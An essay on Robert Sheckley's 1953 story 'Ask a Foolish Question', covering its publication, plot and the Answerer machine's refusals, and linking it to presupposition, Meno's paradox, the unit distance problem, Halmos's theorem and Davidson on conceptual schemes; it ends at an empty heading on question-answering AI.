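# Robert Sheckley's "Ask a Foolish Question": a machine that knows everything but answers only valid questions

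## The story and its publication

Robert Sheckley's "Ask a Foolish Question" (1953) is a science fiction short story about a machine, the Answerer, that knows everything but can answer only what Sheckley calls valid questions. Three groups of visitors cross space to question it, and none gets a useful answer.

The story takes perhaps fifteen minutes to read, and Sheckley does not explain how the machine, the Answerer, works. The story comes up in discussions of AI because the Answerer does nothing except answer questions, and AI researchers have seriously proposed building systems with that restriction. Readers also cite the story when an everyday question-answering tool disappoints them. The blogger jsbookreader (2015), for example, used it in *Ask A Foolish Question* to complain about Google's search engine.

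Sheckley (1928–2005) was a New Yorker who published his first story in 1952, so this one is very early work. Bookforum places his heyday in the 1950s and describes his stories as social satire in science fiction form. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Sheckley, Robert* notes his mordant humor and sudden plot reversals, and finds a good deal of pessimism under the jokes.

### Publication and copyright

The story first appeared in *Science Fiction Stories* No. 1, 1953, a magazine that Robert Lowndes edited for Columbia Publications in New York. Author Wars' *Science Fiction Stories, #1 1953* lists the issue at 132 pages and 35 cents, and describes it as a test of whether the digest format (smaller than the older pulp magazines) was viable. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Science Fiction Stories*, which rates the magazine as respectable but unexceptional, a second trial issue followed in 1954 and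 regular publication began in January 1955. Sheckley published much of his best-known work from these years in *Galaxy*.

The story was published in 1953, but the month is uncertain because the issue carried no date and later sources disagree. SF Encyclopedia gives June 1953, while jsbookreader captions the original illustration December 1953. One small piece of evidence counts against June. The same issue contained Philip K. Dick's "The Eyes Have It", which reached his literary agency on May 13, 1953, according to Philip K. Dick Fans, a site that tracks his manuscripts. A June issue would have left a few weeks at most to sell the story, typeset it and print it. The same site refers to a "late 1953 issue", which seems more likely, though that doesn't confirm December.

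Ballantine reprinted the story in 1955 in Sheckley's second collection, *Citizen in Space*, where most readers would have read it for the next half century. Author Wars' *Ask a Foolish Question* also lists a 1963 anthology, *6 and the Silent Scream*, and *The Robert Sheckley Omnibus* of 1973. Some translators replaced the title. Author Wars records the German *Der Beantworter* ("The Answerer", 1963) and the Italian *Oracolo* ("Oracle", 1964), among others. The Polish title of 1996, *Niewłaściwe pytania*, means roughly "The Wrong Questions" and arguably fits the plot better than Sheckley's own.

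The story is free to read in the United States on Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of out-of-copyright books, which released it on October 11, 2010. Its transcribers reported that they had researched the US copyright extensively and found no evidence of a renewal. Project Gutenberg's catalog page, *Ask a Foolish Question by Robert Sheckley*, lists 1,238 downloads in thirty days.

Renewal matters because US law used to protect a published work for 28 years and grant a second term only if somebody filed for it. jsbookreader explains that Congress dropped this requirement in 1992 but did not restore copyrights that had already lapsed. The change helped only works from 1964 onward, and The Online Books Page's *Galaxy* treats renewals as automatic from that year. For a magazine story from 1953, somebody had to file by about 1981, and apparently nobody did. Copyright may still apply abroad,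 and Standard Ebooks' *Short Fiction*, a free collection of Sheckley's public domain stories, warns readers outside the United States to check their own law. Where copyright lasts for seventy years after the author's death, the story could be protected until the end of 2075.

### The title

The title is the first half of the proverb "Ask a foolish question and you'll get a foolish answer." Many people know it with "silly" instead of "foolish." It is usually a retort that blames the person who asked.

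Sheckley's title leaves off the second half of the saying "Ask a foolish question and you'll get a foolish answer." Nobody in the story gets a foolish answer, and most get no answer at all. The questions are also reasonable by any normal standard, such as a biologist's "What is life?" If they count as foolish, it is only from the point of view of something that already understands everything, which no visitor could be expected to share.

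The magazine printed a short headnote above the story, which suggests that the trouble lies at least partly in the machine. According to the headnote, the way a person phrases a question often determines what type of answer is possible, as well as which answer comes back, so a machine built to reveal everything "might have unsuspected limitations". Sheckley's text supports both this reading and the one that blames the visitors, since the visitors' ideas are wrong and the builders also made a mistake.

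### The plot

Sheckley opens the story with the machine, called the Answerer, alone. Its builders were a race that knew everything, though they never said whether they found their knowledge pleasant. They built the Answerer as a service to less sophisticated races, then left in a way Sheckley calls unique but doesn't describe, and only the Answerer knows where they went.

The Answerer sits on its own planet, circling its own sun, and knows what things are, why they are that way and what it all means. Sheckley calls it "he" and gives it feelings, above all an eagerness to answer. While it waits for visitors, it mumbles the answers to itself. It can answer any question that is "legitimate", a condition the story also calls "proper" and "valid" but never defines. Unhelpful oracles are usually guarding a secret or trying to trick someone, but the Answerer's eagerness rules out both explanations.

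The story then cuts between three parties who have heard the legends and decide to go.

Morran and Lingman are human. Morran is a young physicist from Cal Tech with a long list of questions, including ones about the expansion of the universe, the force that binds atomic nuclei, and relativity. Lingman is an old biologist whose heart can barely stand the launch, even though Morran burns enormous amounts of fuel to keep the acceleration low. Lingman started the project and has spent his life on it, raising money, arguing and piecing together scraps of legend. His two questions are what life is and what death is.

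Lek belongs to a race of beings who walk between the stars and push them aside to lie down. They gather "purple", which they find in tiny quantities embedded in the fabric of space, and pile it into a huge mound. They have done this since the dawn of time, and no one knows why. Lek wants to know what purple is and what the mound is for. He might ask about the stars too, but nothing else strikes him as important.

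The remaining party lives by a "rule of eighteen", under which a nineteenth comes into existence whenever eighteen of them gather in one place. One of them then takes the newcomer aside for instruction, which leaves seventeen, a stable number. They also travel without moving; they are in one place and then in another, with nothing in between. They want to know why the rule holds, how places can differ if there is no distance, and why the stars are cold.

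Much of the comedy comes from how closely the questions fit the lives of those asking. Lek and his brothers have always existed and their number never changes, so it doesn't occur to them to ask about life or death. Lingman, who is dying, can think of nothing else. The humans, Lek's people and the creatures of the eighteen also each have legends in which the vanished builders resembled them. These legends can hardly all be right, but nobody in the story is in a position to notice.

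Lek arrives first, striding from star to star, and picks the Answerer up in his hand. He asks what purple and the mound really mean. The machine knows, but tells him that the question is meaningless. After a few more attempts, he laughs scornfully and leaves.

Alone again, the Answerer thinks that its builders should have made some allowance for "semantic nonsense" and let it try to untangle a muddled question. It can't do so because they didn't. Sheckley comes closest here to identifying a design fault, and he gives the diagnosis to the machine, which can't repair itself.

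Eighteen creatures appear next, all at once and shivering, and look up at the massive Answerer. They ask about distance, why the stars are cold, and why another creature is produced whenever eighteen of them gather. The Answerer can only suggest, hopefully, that they rephrase. Another creature is then produced, and all nineteen vanish.

Morran and Lingman follow a path to some stone steps and a courtyard, as the legends describe, and find what looks to them like a white screen set in a wall. The same machine has now appeared as something small enough to hold in one hand, a looming mass and a plain screen, depending on who was looking. Lingman expects a shocking answer and has warned Morran that the truth will be like nothing they have imagined. When they ask about life, the expanding universe and death, a voice in their heads rejects the terms of each question.

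They keep trying for hours. Lingman realizes fairly quickly that all their basic assumptions are mistaken, and that the Answerer can neither reply in terms of those assumptions nor change them. Morran can't accept this, because he thinks physics and biology must have got some of the basics right. He paces, growing angrier, while Lingman sits against a stone wall with his eyes closed. When Morran finally suggests leaving, the old man doesn't respond.

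Sheckley doesn't state that Lingman has died, but there is little doubt, since he has been describing the skull showing through Lingman's face for several pages. Morran calls out to him twice, and Sheckley writes in the next sentence that the Answerer knew "that that was not the answer". This is most naturally read as a last, bleak reply to Lingman's question about death, in which even dying doesn't tell him what death is. On the flight out he had muttered, wrongly, that he would live long enough to find out.

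The story ends where it began, with the Answerer alone, mumbling to itself the true questions, which no one will ever ask, and their answers. It remembers what its builders once knew and then forgot: "In order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer." Sheckley offers no argument for this claim, which may or may not be true outside the story.

The story tends to remind readers of Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that spends millions of years on the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything and answers 42. Standard Ebooks points out that Sheckley's story came 26 years before Adams's novel, and jsbookreader wonders whether it inspired him. Adams admired Sheckley, but the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, and Adams said he read *Dimension of Miracles*, the Sheckley novel that critics most often compare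 with the *Guide*, only after writing his own book. The machines also fail in different ways, since Deep Thought gives its owners an answer to a question they never understood, while Sheckley's Answerer won't answer an invalid question at all.

### Presupposition and oracle AI

Lingman's diagnosis is that a false assumption can leave a question without an answer. Philosophers and linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, meaning something that must be true for the question to have any true answer. "When did you stop smoking?" presupposes that the person used to smoke and has since stopped. For someone who has never smoked, there is no correct date, so more knowledge doesn't help. By contrast, "How many cigarettes did Parisians smoke on May 13, 1953?" has a true answer that nobody knows but that a machine that knew everything could give. In ordinary conversation a false presupposition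 does little harm, because the non-smoker can say "I never smoked", which corrects the question instead of answering it.

An oracle AI is a proposed AI system that does nothing but answer questions. It is often imagined as superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

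## What makes a question valid for the Answerer

The Answerer refuses some questions because they presuppose something false, but that doesn't explain all of its refusals. The story never defines "valid", so the rule has to be inferred from the conversations. Sheckley gives about a dozen exchanges, and in several the narrator adds what the machine knows but doesn't say. The last column below is an interpretation, and a few rows could arguably be classified differently.

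| Visitor | Question or request | Reply | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lek | Tell me what I am | He is "a partiality" and "an indication" | Nothing |
| Lek | What does gathering purple really mean? | The question has no meaning | It asks about part of something larger |
| The eighteen | If there is no distance, how can things be in other places? | Rephrase the question | There is distance |
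| The eighteen | Why are the stars cold? | None | The explanation doesn't involve stars or coldness |
| The eighteen | Why is there a rule of eighteen? | None | It asks about part of something larger |
| Lingman | What is life? | No meaning; life is a partial phenomenon | It asks about part of something larger |
| Lingman | Of what is life a part? | No answer in this form | He still has his own idea of life |
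| Morran | Answer it in your own terms | The machine can only answer questions | It contains no new question |
| Morran | Is the universe expanding? | "Expansion" doesn't apply | The universe isn't what he thinks it is |
| Morran | Can you tell us anything? | Yes, if the question is valid | Nothing |
| Morran | What is death? | The machine can't explain an anthropomorphism | The concept is partly false and partly incomplete |
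| Lingman | Are anthropomorphisms unreal? | They are false truths or partial truths | Nothing |
| Lingman | Which applies here? | Both | Nothing |

### Why the machine refuses

The most common problem is that a visitor asks about part of something larger. The explanation of purple and the mound is part of a larger one that Lek hasn't asked for. The questions about the rule of eighteen and life have the same problem.

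Lingman tries to fix this by asking about the larger thing, but the machine refuses again because he is still thinking of life in his own limited way. Perhaps "life" is a category like "weeds". Each weed belongs to a plant family, but nobody can say which family weeds in general belong to, because gardeners group them for gardening reasons. Lingman may have grouped things for human reasons without realizing it.

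Refusals like these go beyond ordinary presupposition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen describe Bas van Fraassen's account of why-questions. Roughly, a why-question doesn't arise if what it asks about isn't true, and it arises but has no answer if what it asks about is true but nothing explains it. Suppose ten people have untreated syphilis, only John develops paresis (a brain disease that syphilis can cause), and pure chance decides who gets it. "Why John and not the other nine?" then has no answer, even for a machine that knows everything.

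The eighteen's question about why the stars are cold is different. According to the narrator, the Answerer knows why, but it can't explain in terms of stars or coldness. The question looks good by van Fraassen's standard, so the Answerer's standard must be stricter. A valid question must have a true answer and be asked in concepts the machine can use to state that answer.

Other questions fail in the ordinary way, by assuming something false. The eighteen assume that there is no distance, and there is, though it isn't what they imagine. Morran's question about the expanding universe seems to require a yes or no, but both can mislead when a question rests on a false assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example "Was there a quorum at the meeting?", asked about a meeting that never happened. It calls "The meeting did not take place" a corrective answer. The non-smoker's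 "I never smoked" was also a corrective answer, and so is the Answerer's reply to Morran, which he hears as a refusal.

Lingman explains the problem to Morran with an example from astrology. If someone asked why they were born under Scorpio in conjunction with Saturn, Lingman says, he couldn't answer in terms of the zodiac, because the zodiac has nothing to do with it. The question wrongly assumes that births and constellations have a connection that calls for a reason.

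The comparison works well, but Lingman doesn't mention that he could easily answer in other terms. He could say that anyone born in early November is a Scorpio, that this person was born then because his parents conceived him in February, and that Saturn happened to be in that part of the sky that year. Most people would say something like this without thinking about it, and the asker would be better informed.

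Morran asks for the same favor when he tells the machine to answer in its own terms. It replies that it can only answer questions, probably because his order has no question inside it. The "it" in his order only refers back to a question the machine has already rejected, and he really wants the machine to find a better question and answer that. Lek also gave an order, "Tell me what I am," but the machine didn't object, and that order does have a question inside it. Accepting an order as a way of asking also fits the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives as standard, that asking a question is a kind of request.

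### What the visitors do learn

The visitors do get some answers. The Answerer tells Lek that he is a partiality, which he takes as an insult. It tells Lingman nearly the same thing about life, but as its reason for refusing to answer. The difference between answering and refusing is therefore less clear than the Answerer suggests.

The humans get further. The machine calls death an anthropomorphism, meaning that humans have read something of themselves into the world. Lingman eagerly asks whether anthropomorphisms are unreal. The machine replies that they are either false truths or partial truths about a partial situation, and that death is both.

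The visitor also learns from each refusal that a concept is wrong, and the wording gives some idea of how. "Life" is incomplete, "expansion" doesn't apply, and the universe as Morran views it is an illusion. The last of these would be a useful finding for a physicist. Lingman says that they have at least found out that their inferences are wrong. This is still far less than they came for, because knowing that a concept is wrong doesn't supply the right one.

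The questions that work tend to be about the asker, the machine or a concept. "Are anthropomorphisms unreal?" is about a concept, whereas "What is death?" relies on one. Asking about concepts one at a time looks promising, and two such questions got more out of the machine than any others. Sheckley then writes that this was the closest the men got. They keep trying for hours, but he reports none of the questions they ask in that time, so the reader has to trust that the method stopped working.

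The other visitors hardly test it. Lek gives up after a few attempts, and when the machine asks the eighteen to rephrase, they seem to move on to their next question. The story shows nobody asking the Answerer for an example of a valid question. Morran asks Lingman, not the Answerer, how they are supposed to know the right question.

### Unable or not allowed

The story mixes limits on what the machine can say with limits on what it is allowed to try. When Lek's questions fail, the narrator asks how anyone could tell a blind man the sensation of green, which suggests that no answer was possible. But the next lines, "Answerer didn't try. He wasn't supposed to," describe a rule that the builders made.

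The comparison with blindness is also weaker than it looks. A Johns Hopkins University study found that people born blind understand color much as sighted people do, according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). They know, for instance, that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and why. Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, thinks that talking to people conveys this deeper understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts, such as that marigolds are yellow. Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts.

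None of this gives anyone the sensation of green, so the narrator's point still holds if the sensation is what matters. But Lek wanted an explanation of purple, and conversation seems to convey explanations well. Blind people do have an advantage over Lek, who had only one short visit, because they talk for years with sighted people who share their language.

The Answerer complains that its builders should have permitted it to try to untangle "semantic nonsense". It already knows the right questions and mumbles them to itself between visits. A visitor who eavesdropped might have heard more than one who asked a question, although the story also says that nobody could understand the true questions. The builders should have expected less sophisticated races to ask unsophisticated questions.

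To fix this, the builders could simply have let the machine say which word was causing the trouble and suggest a better question, as some AI systems now do. That might not have been enough, because the visitors and the machine have different conceptual schemes (the sets of categories through which they describe the world) and, as *Editorial* (Braude, 2011) suggests, there may be no neat way to translate between them. But the builders' rule prevented the machine from finding out whether such help would work.

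### The arrow and the sun

Near the end, Morran compares himself and Lingman to a "bushman" who asks a physicist why he can't shoot his arrow into the sun. Morran says the physicist could explain it only in his own terms, and Lingman replies that the physicist wouldn't even attempt it.

The wording is dated. "Bushman" is an old name for the San, the hunter-gatherer peoples of southern Africa. Some San still use it, but many South Africans now consider it insulting. Morran also says "savages". The prejudice matters to the argument because the comparison only works if a hunter-gatherer couldn't follow an explanation.

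The physicist could obviously explain why the man can't shoot his arrow into the sun. The sun is very far away, and the arrow slows down and falls back long before it gets there. This answer is short and true, and the man has probably watched many more arrows fall than the physicist has. His question doesn't need correcting either, because its premise is true.

If he wanted more detail, the physicist could give him NASA's explanation. A spacecraft has to go upward at 25,000 miles an hour just to escape Earth. If it then headed straight for the sun, it would miss, because Earth is moving sideways at about 67,000 miles an hour and the spacecraft keeps that motion unless something cancels it. Getting to the sun takes 55 times as much energy as getting to Mars. This would surprise plenty of educated people, but the explanation takes a few minutes and needs no equations.

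An explanation for the archer could be one sentence, a few minutes' talk or a course in orbital mechanics, and each would be true as far as it went. The Answerer doesn't offer short versions. Morran half notices the issue when he asks how anyone would explain relativity to the same man while "maintaining scientific rigor". The demand for rigor is most of what makes that explanation hard, and physics teachers relax it all the time.

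In Morran's defense, the archer and the physicist already agree about arrows, the sun and falling, while the visitors supposedly have all their basic assumptions wrong. His next comparison, a worm asking a superman about dirt, is closer to their situation. But a worm that could ask about the nature of dirt would be more intelligent than an ordinary worm, and Lingman has just had a short, fairly productive discussion of partial truths with the machine.

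### Three other machines

In Isaac Asimov's *Jokester* (1956), the breakdown happens at a different point. The giant computer Multivac can solve all of humanity's problems if somebody asks it meaningful questions, but those get harder to find as knowledge grows. Only about twelve people in the world, called Grand Masters, can find them, and they work by an intuition they can't explain. Other specialists translate the replies, because a Multivac that could put everything into words itself would be at least four times as bulky.

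In Asimov's story, a Grand Master named Meyerhof asks where jokes come from. The question sounds idiotic, and the analyst who translates the reply mutters "Ask a foolish question" before reading it out. The answer is that aliens planted the jokes in human minds to study human psychology. Meyerhof had no theory that pointed to aliens; he felt that these were the right questions. Sheckley's visitors seem to lack the knowledge to ask the right questions, whereas most people in Asimov's story lack the talent, and a society can organize itself around the few who have it.

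The Oracle in Stecher's *Perfect Answer* (1958) has the flexibility that the Answerer's builders left out. It answers nearly every question promptly, in whatever way the asker can best understand. It admits that its answers aren't necessarily the objective truth, only the truest version the asker can follow.

An advanced race, alarmed by how fast humans were spreading, built several thousand of these Oracles as weapons. They do their damage by answering correctly. People who have an Oracle stop learning things for themselves, and on the planet in the story, the great building where scholars used to study stands empty. If somebody then takes the Oracle away, these people have nothing to fall back on. An explorer named Farnum works this out and shoots his partner, who wants the machine for himself. Farnum then realizes he can't fly their ship alone and sets off to consult the Oracle, telling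 himself he will ask only one question. The Answerer is fairly harmless by comparison, since Lek goes home unsatisfied but presumably still knows how to gather purple.

The builders of Douglas Adams's Deep Thought tell it that they want "the Answer". When it asks what the answer should be to, they reply with life, the universe and everything, which is a list of topics, not a question. Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, a paper on the theory that everything in the universe is a computer, quotes this scene to argue that finding the question can be harder than finding the answer. The Answerer would presumably have rejected the builders' request, as it rejected Morran's question.

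Deep Thought accepts the job anyway and raises the problem only after announcing its answer. Unlike the Answerer, it can do something about the problem. It designs an even greater computer, the Earth, to work out the question, but aliens destroy the Earth five minutes before it finishes.

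## Must a questioner already know most of the answer?

Sheckley's closing line, "In order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer," is false if it means that the asker must know most of the facts. Someone who asks a librarian when the building closes may have no idea, and the librarian can still answer. The line is more plausible if it means that the asker must already have most of the concepts. The asker has to know what closing is and how clocks work, and the missing fact, that the building closes at eight, is small compared with that knowledge.

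### Meno's paradox

Plato's *Meno*, written about 2,400 years ago, contains a more extreme version of the thought (quoted here from W. R. M. Lamb's translation of 1924). Socrates and a young aristocrat, Meno, have failed to define virtue. Meno asks how Socrates can look for a thing when he doesn't know at all what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates this as the dilemma that a person can't inquire either into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

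If the dilemma were sound, nobody could learn anything by asking. Sheckley's version is milder, because a person who knows most of an answer can still ask for the rest.

The usual reply is that people rarely have either complete knowledge or pure ignorance, and the article *Plato: Meno* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the choice between them a false dichotomy. Fordham University's *Meno's Paradox* illustrates pure ignorance with the chiliagon. Someone with no idea what a chiliagon is can't tell whether it has 1,000 angles or 1,001, but someone who knows only that it is a polygon can already ask how many angles it has. Similarly, a detective can look for whoever broke a window without knowing who it was. That description identifies one person, and the detective can use it to test suspects, because the culprit must have been there when the glass broke.

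Socrates demonstrates by drawing a square with sides two feet long and asking an enslaved boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, which gives four times the original area, and then three, which gives nine square feet when he needs eight. He understands the question even though he answers it wrong, and he can see for himself that each guess fails. The correct length is 2√2 feet, which no fraction expresses exactly, and the boy has presumably never heard of such numbers. Socrates gets around this by telling him to point to the line if he would rather not calculate. After much prompting, the boy agrees that the diagonal of the original square has the right length.

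In Plato's own explanation, Socrates suggests that the soul learned everything in earlier lives and only needs reminding, in which case the asker already knows the whole answer. He then declines to vouch for the details.

Meno's worry is stronger when the question is "What is X?", because the asker's idea of X may itself be wrong. Meno and Socrates were asking what virtue is, and both of Lingman's questions have this form. The boy could check his guesses by working out areas, but Lingman has no comparable test for a theory of life.

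### The unit distance problem

Mathematics has a good counterexample to the stronger reading of Sheckley's line. In a 1946 paper, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row, with one unit between neighbors, give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Large grids do better still after careful rescaling. According to Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), Erdős conjectured in the same paper that no arrangement could do much better than the grid, meaning that the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, however small.

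On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is fixed and above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement grows slowly, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10^21, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed δ above zero. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof.

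So Erdős asked a good question while believing the wrong answer, which he believed for the rest of his life. He couldn't have known most of the right answer, because the disproof relies on a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964, eighteen years after he asked. In the same 1946 paper, he asked how few different distances n points can determine, and Computational Complexity notes that he made no guess at the answer. Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved that problem in 2011.

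A defender of Sheckley could reply that Erdős knew a great deal. He knew what points and distances are, and he had proved that the maximum lies between slightly more than n and roughly n^(3/2). This is fair, but it supports only the weaker reading, in which the asker needs the concepts.

Even the weaker reading needs some care, because an answer and its explanation can require different concepts. The answer to whether Erdős's conjecture is true is "no", which requires no concepts beyond those in the question, but the explanation requires many more. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce more pairs of points exactly one unit apart. Most people could understand the question and the answer after a few minutes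 of geometry, but understanding the explanation takes years of study.

Knowing part of an answer helps people find the rest. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), written by nine mathematicians to accompany the result, Timothy Gowers imagines guiding an expert to the proof with a series of short hints. The first is "Look for a counterexample." This is nominally worth one bit of information, because the only alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers thinks it was worth more, since nearly everybody believed the conjecture. He had thought about the problem a little himself, and trying to disprove the conjecture never occurred to him. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, thinks most of the human effort probably went into trying to prove Erdős's conjecture.

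Sheckley would therefore have made a more defensible claim if he had written that you must know some of the answer to find it. But the Answerer exists so that its visitors don't have to search.

### An Answerer for two projections

The mathematicians Böttcher and Spitkovsky (2017), in *Robert Sheckley's Answerer for two orthogonal projections*, compare Sheckley's machine to a theorem of Paul Halmos. They claim that the theorem can settle any question about the operators generated by two orthogonal projections, provided the question isn't foolish.

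An orthogonal projection moves every point to the nearest point on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. For example, projecting onto the horizontal axis takes (3, 5) to (3, 0), and projecting again changes nothing. Let P be this projection and Q the projection onto another line through the origin. Applying Q and then P (written PQ) usually gives a different result from applying P and then Q.

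Halmos's theorem covers any pair of projections P and Q, even in a space with infinitely many dimensions. It splits the space into up to four trivial parts, where each projection either keeps everything or sends everything to zero, and one remaining part, where P and Q behave like projections onto two lines in a plane. In an actual plane, a single number x, the squared cosine of the angle between the lines, describes the pair. In general, x is an operator. Questions about anything built from P and Q then become questions about x, which are usually much easier.

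One such question is how much PQ + QP can stretch things. The norm of an operator, written with double bars, is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. Böttcher and Spitkovsky derive this formula in about half a page:

‖PQ + QP‖ = ‖PQ‖² + ‖PQ‖

A mathematician named Walters had written a paper mainly about this one formula. The formula is easy to check in the plane with x = 1/4, which puts the lines 60 degrees apart. P has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and Q has rows (1/4, √3/4) and (√3/4, 3/4). Their product PQ has rows (1/4, √3/4) and (0, 0). The norm of PQ is the length of its first row, √(1/16 + 3/16) = 1/2, so the right-hand side of the formula is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4.

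On the left, PQ + QP has the rows (1/2, √3/4) and (√3/4, 0). This matrix is symmetric, so its norm is its largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that it keeps on the same line. The eigenvalues solve λ² − λ/2 − 3/16 = 0, so they are 3/4 and −1/4. The norm is therefore 3/4, and the two sides are equal.

The negative eigenvalue shows a slip in the paper. Böttcher and Spitkovsky justify their last step by describing PQ + QP as positive semi-definite, which would mean it has no negative eigenvalues. The formula is unaffected because the eigenvalues in the plane are always x + √x and x − √x, and the first is always larger in absolute value.

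Böttcher and Spitkovsky quote Sheckley's closing line as the essence of the story, but their example counts against its stronger reading, since someone can ask for the norm of PQ + QP without knowing any part of it. The asker only needs to know that the question has an answer, and the fixed vocabulary guarantees this because every operator built from P and Q has a norm. Unlike Lingman, a student can check that a question is valid before asking it.

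A fixed vocabulary doesn't supply the answers, though. The unit distance problem also had one, but stayed open for 80 years. Halmos's theorem adds a method, but its subject is so narrow that it doesn't cover even a question about three projections. It also doesn't show which questions are worth asking, which is presumably what Böttcher and Spitkovsky mean when they call asking the right questions the real challenge.

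Mathematicians don't always state their questions clearly either. Erdős sometimes left his problems ambiguous, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each when he collected them on a website. The Answerer's builders didn't let it interpret its visitors' questions in this way.

### Finding the question by elimination

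Lingman has no theorem for identifying valid questions, but he might get quite far by elimination. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that he has 1,000 concepts and ten forms of question, such as "Is A part of B?" and "Does A cause B?" Each form has two slots, which he can fill in 1,000 × 1,000 ways, counting order, so he has 10 million candidate questions. Suppose also that exactly one of these is the valid question he needs, and that the Answerer will tell him whether it is in a given half of the list.

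Each yes-or-no reply halves the list. With 23 replies Lingman could search about 8.4 million candidates (2^23), which isn't quite enough, but with 24 he could search about 16.8 million and would find the question. The men spend hours in front of the machine, so they would have plenty of time to get 24 replies.

Longer questions make surprisingly little difference. With five slots instead of two, there would be 10 quadrillion candidates, and 54 replies would be enough.

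The Answerer might refuse to cooperate, but it does tell Morran that it can answer valid questions about the nature of things, so it is at least willing to talk about which questions it accepts.

The method fails if the question needs a concept that isn't among the 1,000. No number of replies about the list would find it, though Lingman could use one extra reply to check whether it's there before searching. This is the strongest support for Sheckley's line. A visitor who has the right concepts needs only 24 replies to find the right question, but one who lacks them can't find it by rearranging the concepts he has.

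A questioner who lacks a concept may still be able to learn it. People often learn new concepts through definitions that use old ones. For example, a textbook can build the exotic-sounding number systems in the unit distance proof from addition and multiplication. Lingman is permanently stuck only if nobody could teach him the missing concept starting from those he has.

### Is the Answerer's own view privileged?

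The philosopher Stephen Braude doubts that the Answerer has better concepts than its visitors. In a 2011 editorial for the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, he argues that Sheckley drew the wrong moral from his own story. Every creature can experience only some of what there is, and its language describes only some aspects of that experience. This applies to the builders as much as to Lek. Braude concludes that no set of questions is free of perspective, so the questions the Answerer accepts are no deeper than the ones it rejects. Perhaps the builders were satisfied for the time being that they understood nature as they experienced it, as scientists have often been before changing their minds.

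Braude has a point about the builders. We have only the narrator's word that they knew everything, and they failed to foresee that less sophisticated races would ask muddled questions. But even if every question comes from some perspective, some perspectives can be better than others. A person with normal color vision can tell apart objects that look identical to someone who sees only shades of gray, and can also predict which objects will look identical to that person. The person who sees only gray can't do either in return. Erdős's question reflected a particular human interest, but its answer is the same for everybody.

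The Answerer seems to have this kind of advantage. It knows that distance exists, though not as the eighteen see it, and it can tell the humans that "life" refers to part of something larger. None of the visitors can assess the Answerer's ideas in the same way.

This also makes it hard to believe that neither side can understand any of the other's concepts. The best-known argument against that possibility is in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson treats a difference between conceptual schemes as a failure of translation between languages, and he first considers total failure. A wholly alien scheme would have to be a language whose sentences are largely true but impossible to translate. Davidson thinks nobody can make sense of this, because our understanding of what it is for a foreign sentence to be true depends on translation.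 For example, an English speaker says that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

Davidson then turns to partial failure. Suppose a ketch sails past, and a friend with good eyesight calls it a "yawl", which is a similar kind of boat. The friend probably uses the word a little differently and hasn't misjudged where the mast is. An observer can tell only because the two of them agree about nearly everything else. Davidson argues that all interpretation works this way. To understand a speaker, an interpreter has to count him right about most things, so nobody could be in a position to judge that another being's concepts or beliefs were radically different from his own.

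Lingman's conclusion that all the humans' basic assumptions are wrong looks doubtful on this view. The Answerer understood him well enough to diagnose his questions, so by Davidson's reasoning it must have found him right about much else. Presumably there was a courtyard, for example, and Morran was standing in it. The humans also followed the machine's distinction between false truths and partial truths. If they shared this much, the Answerer could have used it to start explaining the rest.

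Davidson's argument doesn't quite settle the matter, because he mentions in passing that he will neglect possible asymmetries. Sheckley's story is about an asymmetry, since the Answerer can apparently grasp the visitors' concepts but they can't grasp its own. The philosopher Howard Sankey identifies another gap in the argument. It may be incoherent to express an idea in a language while claiming that the language can't express it, but only claiming that two languages don't match avoids this problem. Sheckley avoids it in much the same way, by telling the reader that the Answerer knows what purple is and never trying to say what it knows.

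The American philosopher Thomas Nagel compares ordinary adults with people who have the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old (Edward, 2009, *Nagel on Conceivability*). The adults can conceive of things that these people can't, so there might be beings who can conceive of things that ordinary adults can't. Edward doesn't find this argument convincing as it stands, because Nagel explains why the idea is intuitive but doesn't answer the philosophers who reject it.

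Edward gives his own example, in which a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate on the board. The child has every concept in the explanation but still can't follow the details.

Someone can therefore have the right concepts and still not understand a full answer. But the child's question was valid, and the short answer, that checkmate was coming, was true and informative. Lingman might never have followed a complete account of life either, but a short answer would still have told him more than the machine did.

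## The Answerer compared with question-answering AI

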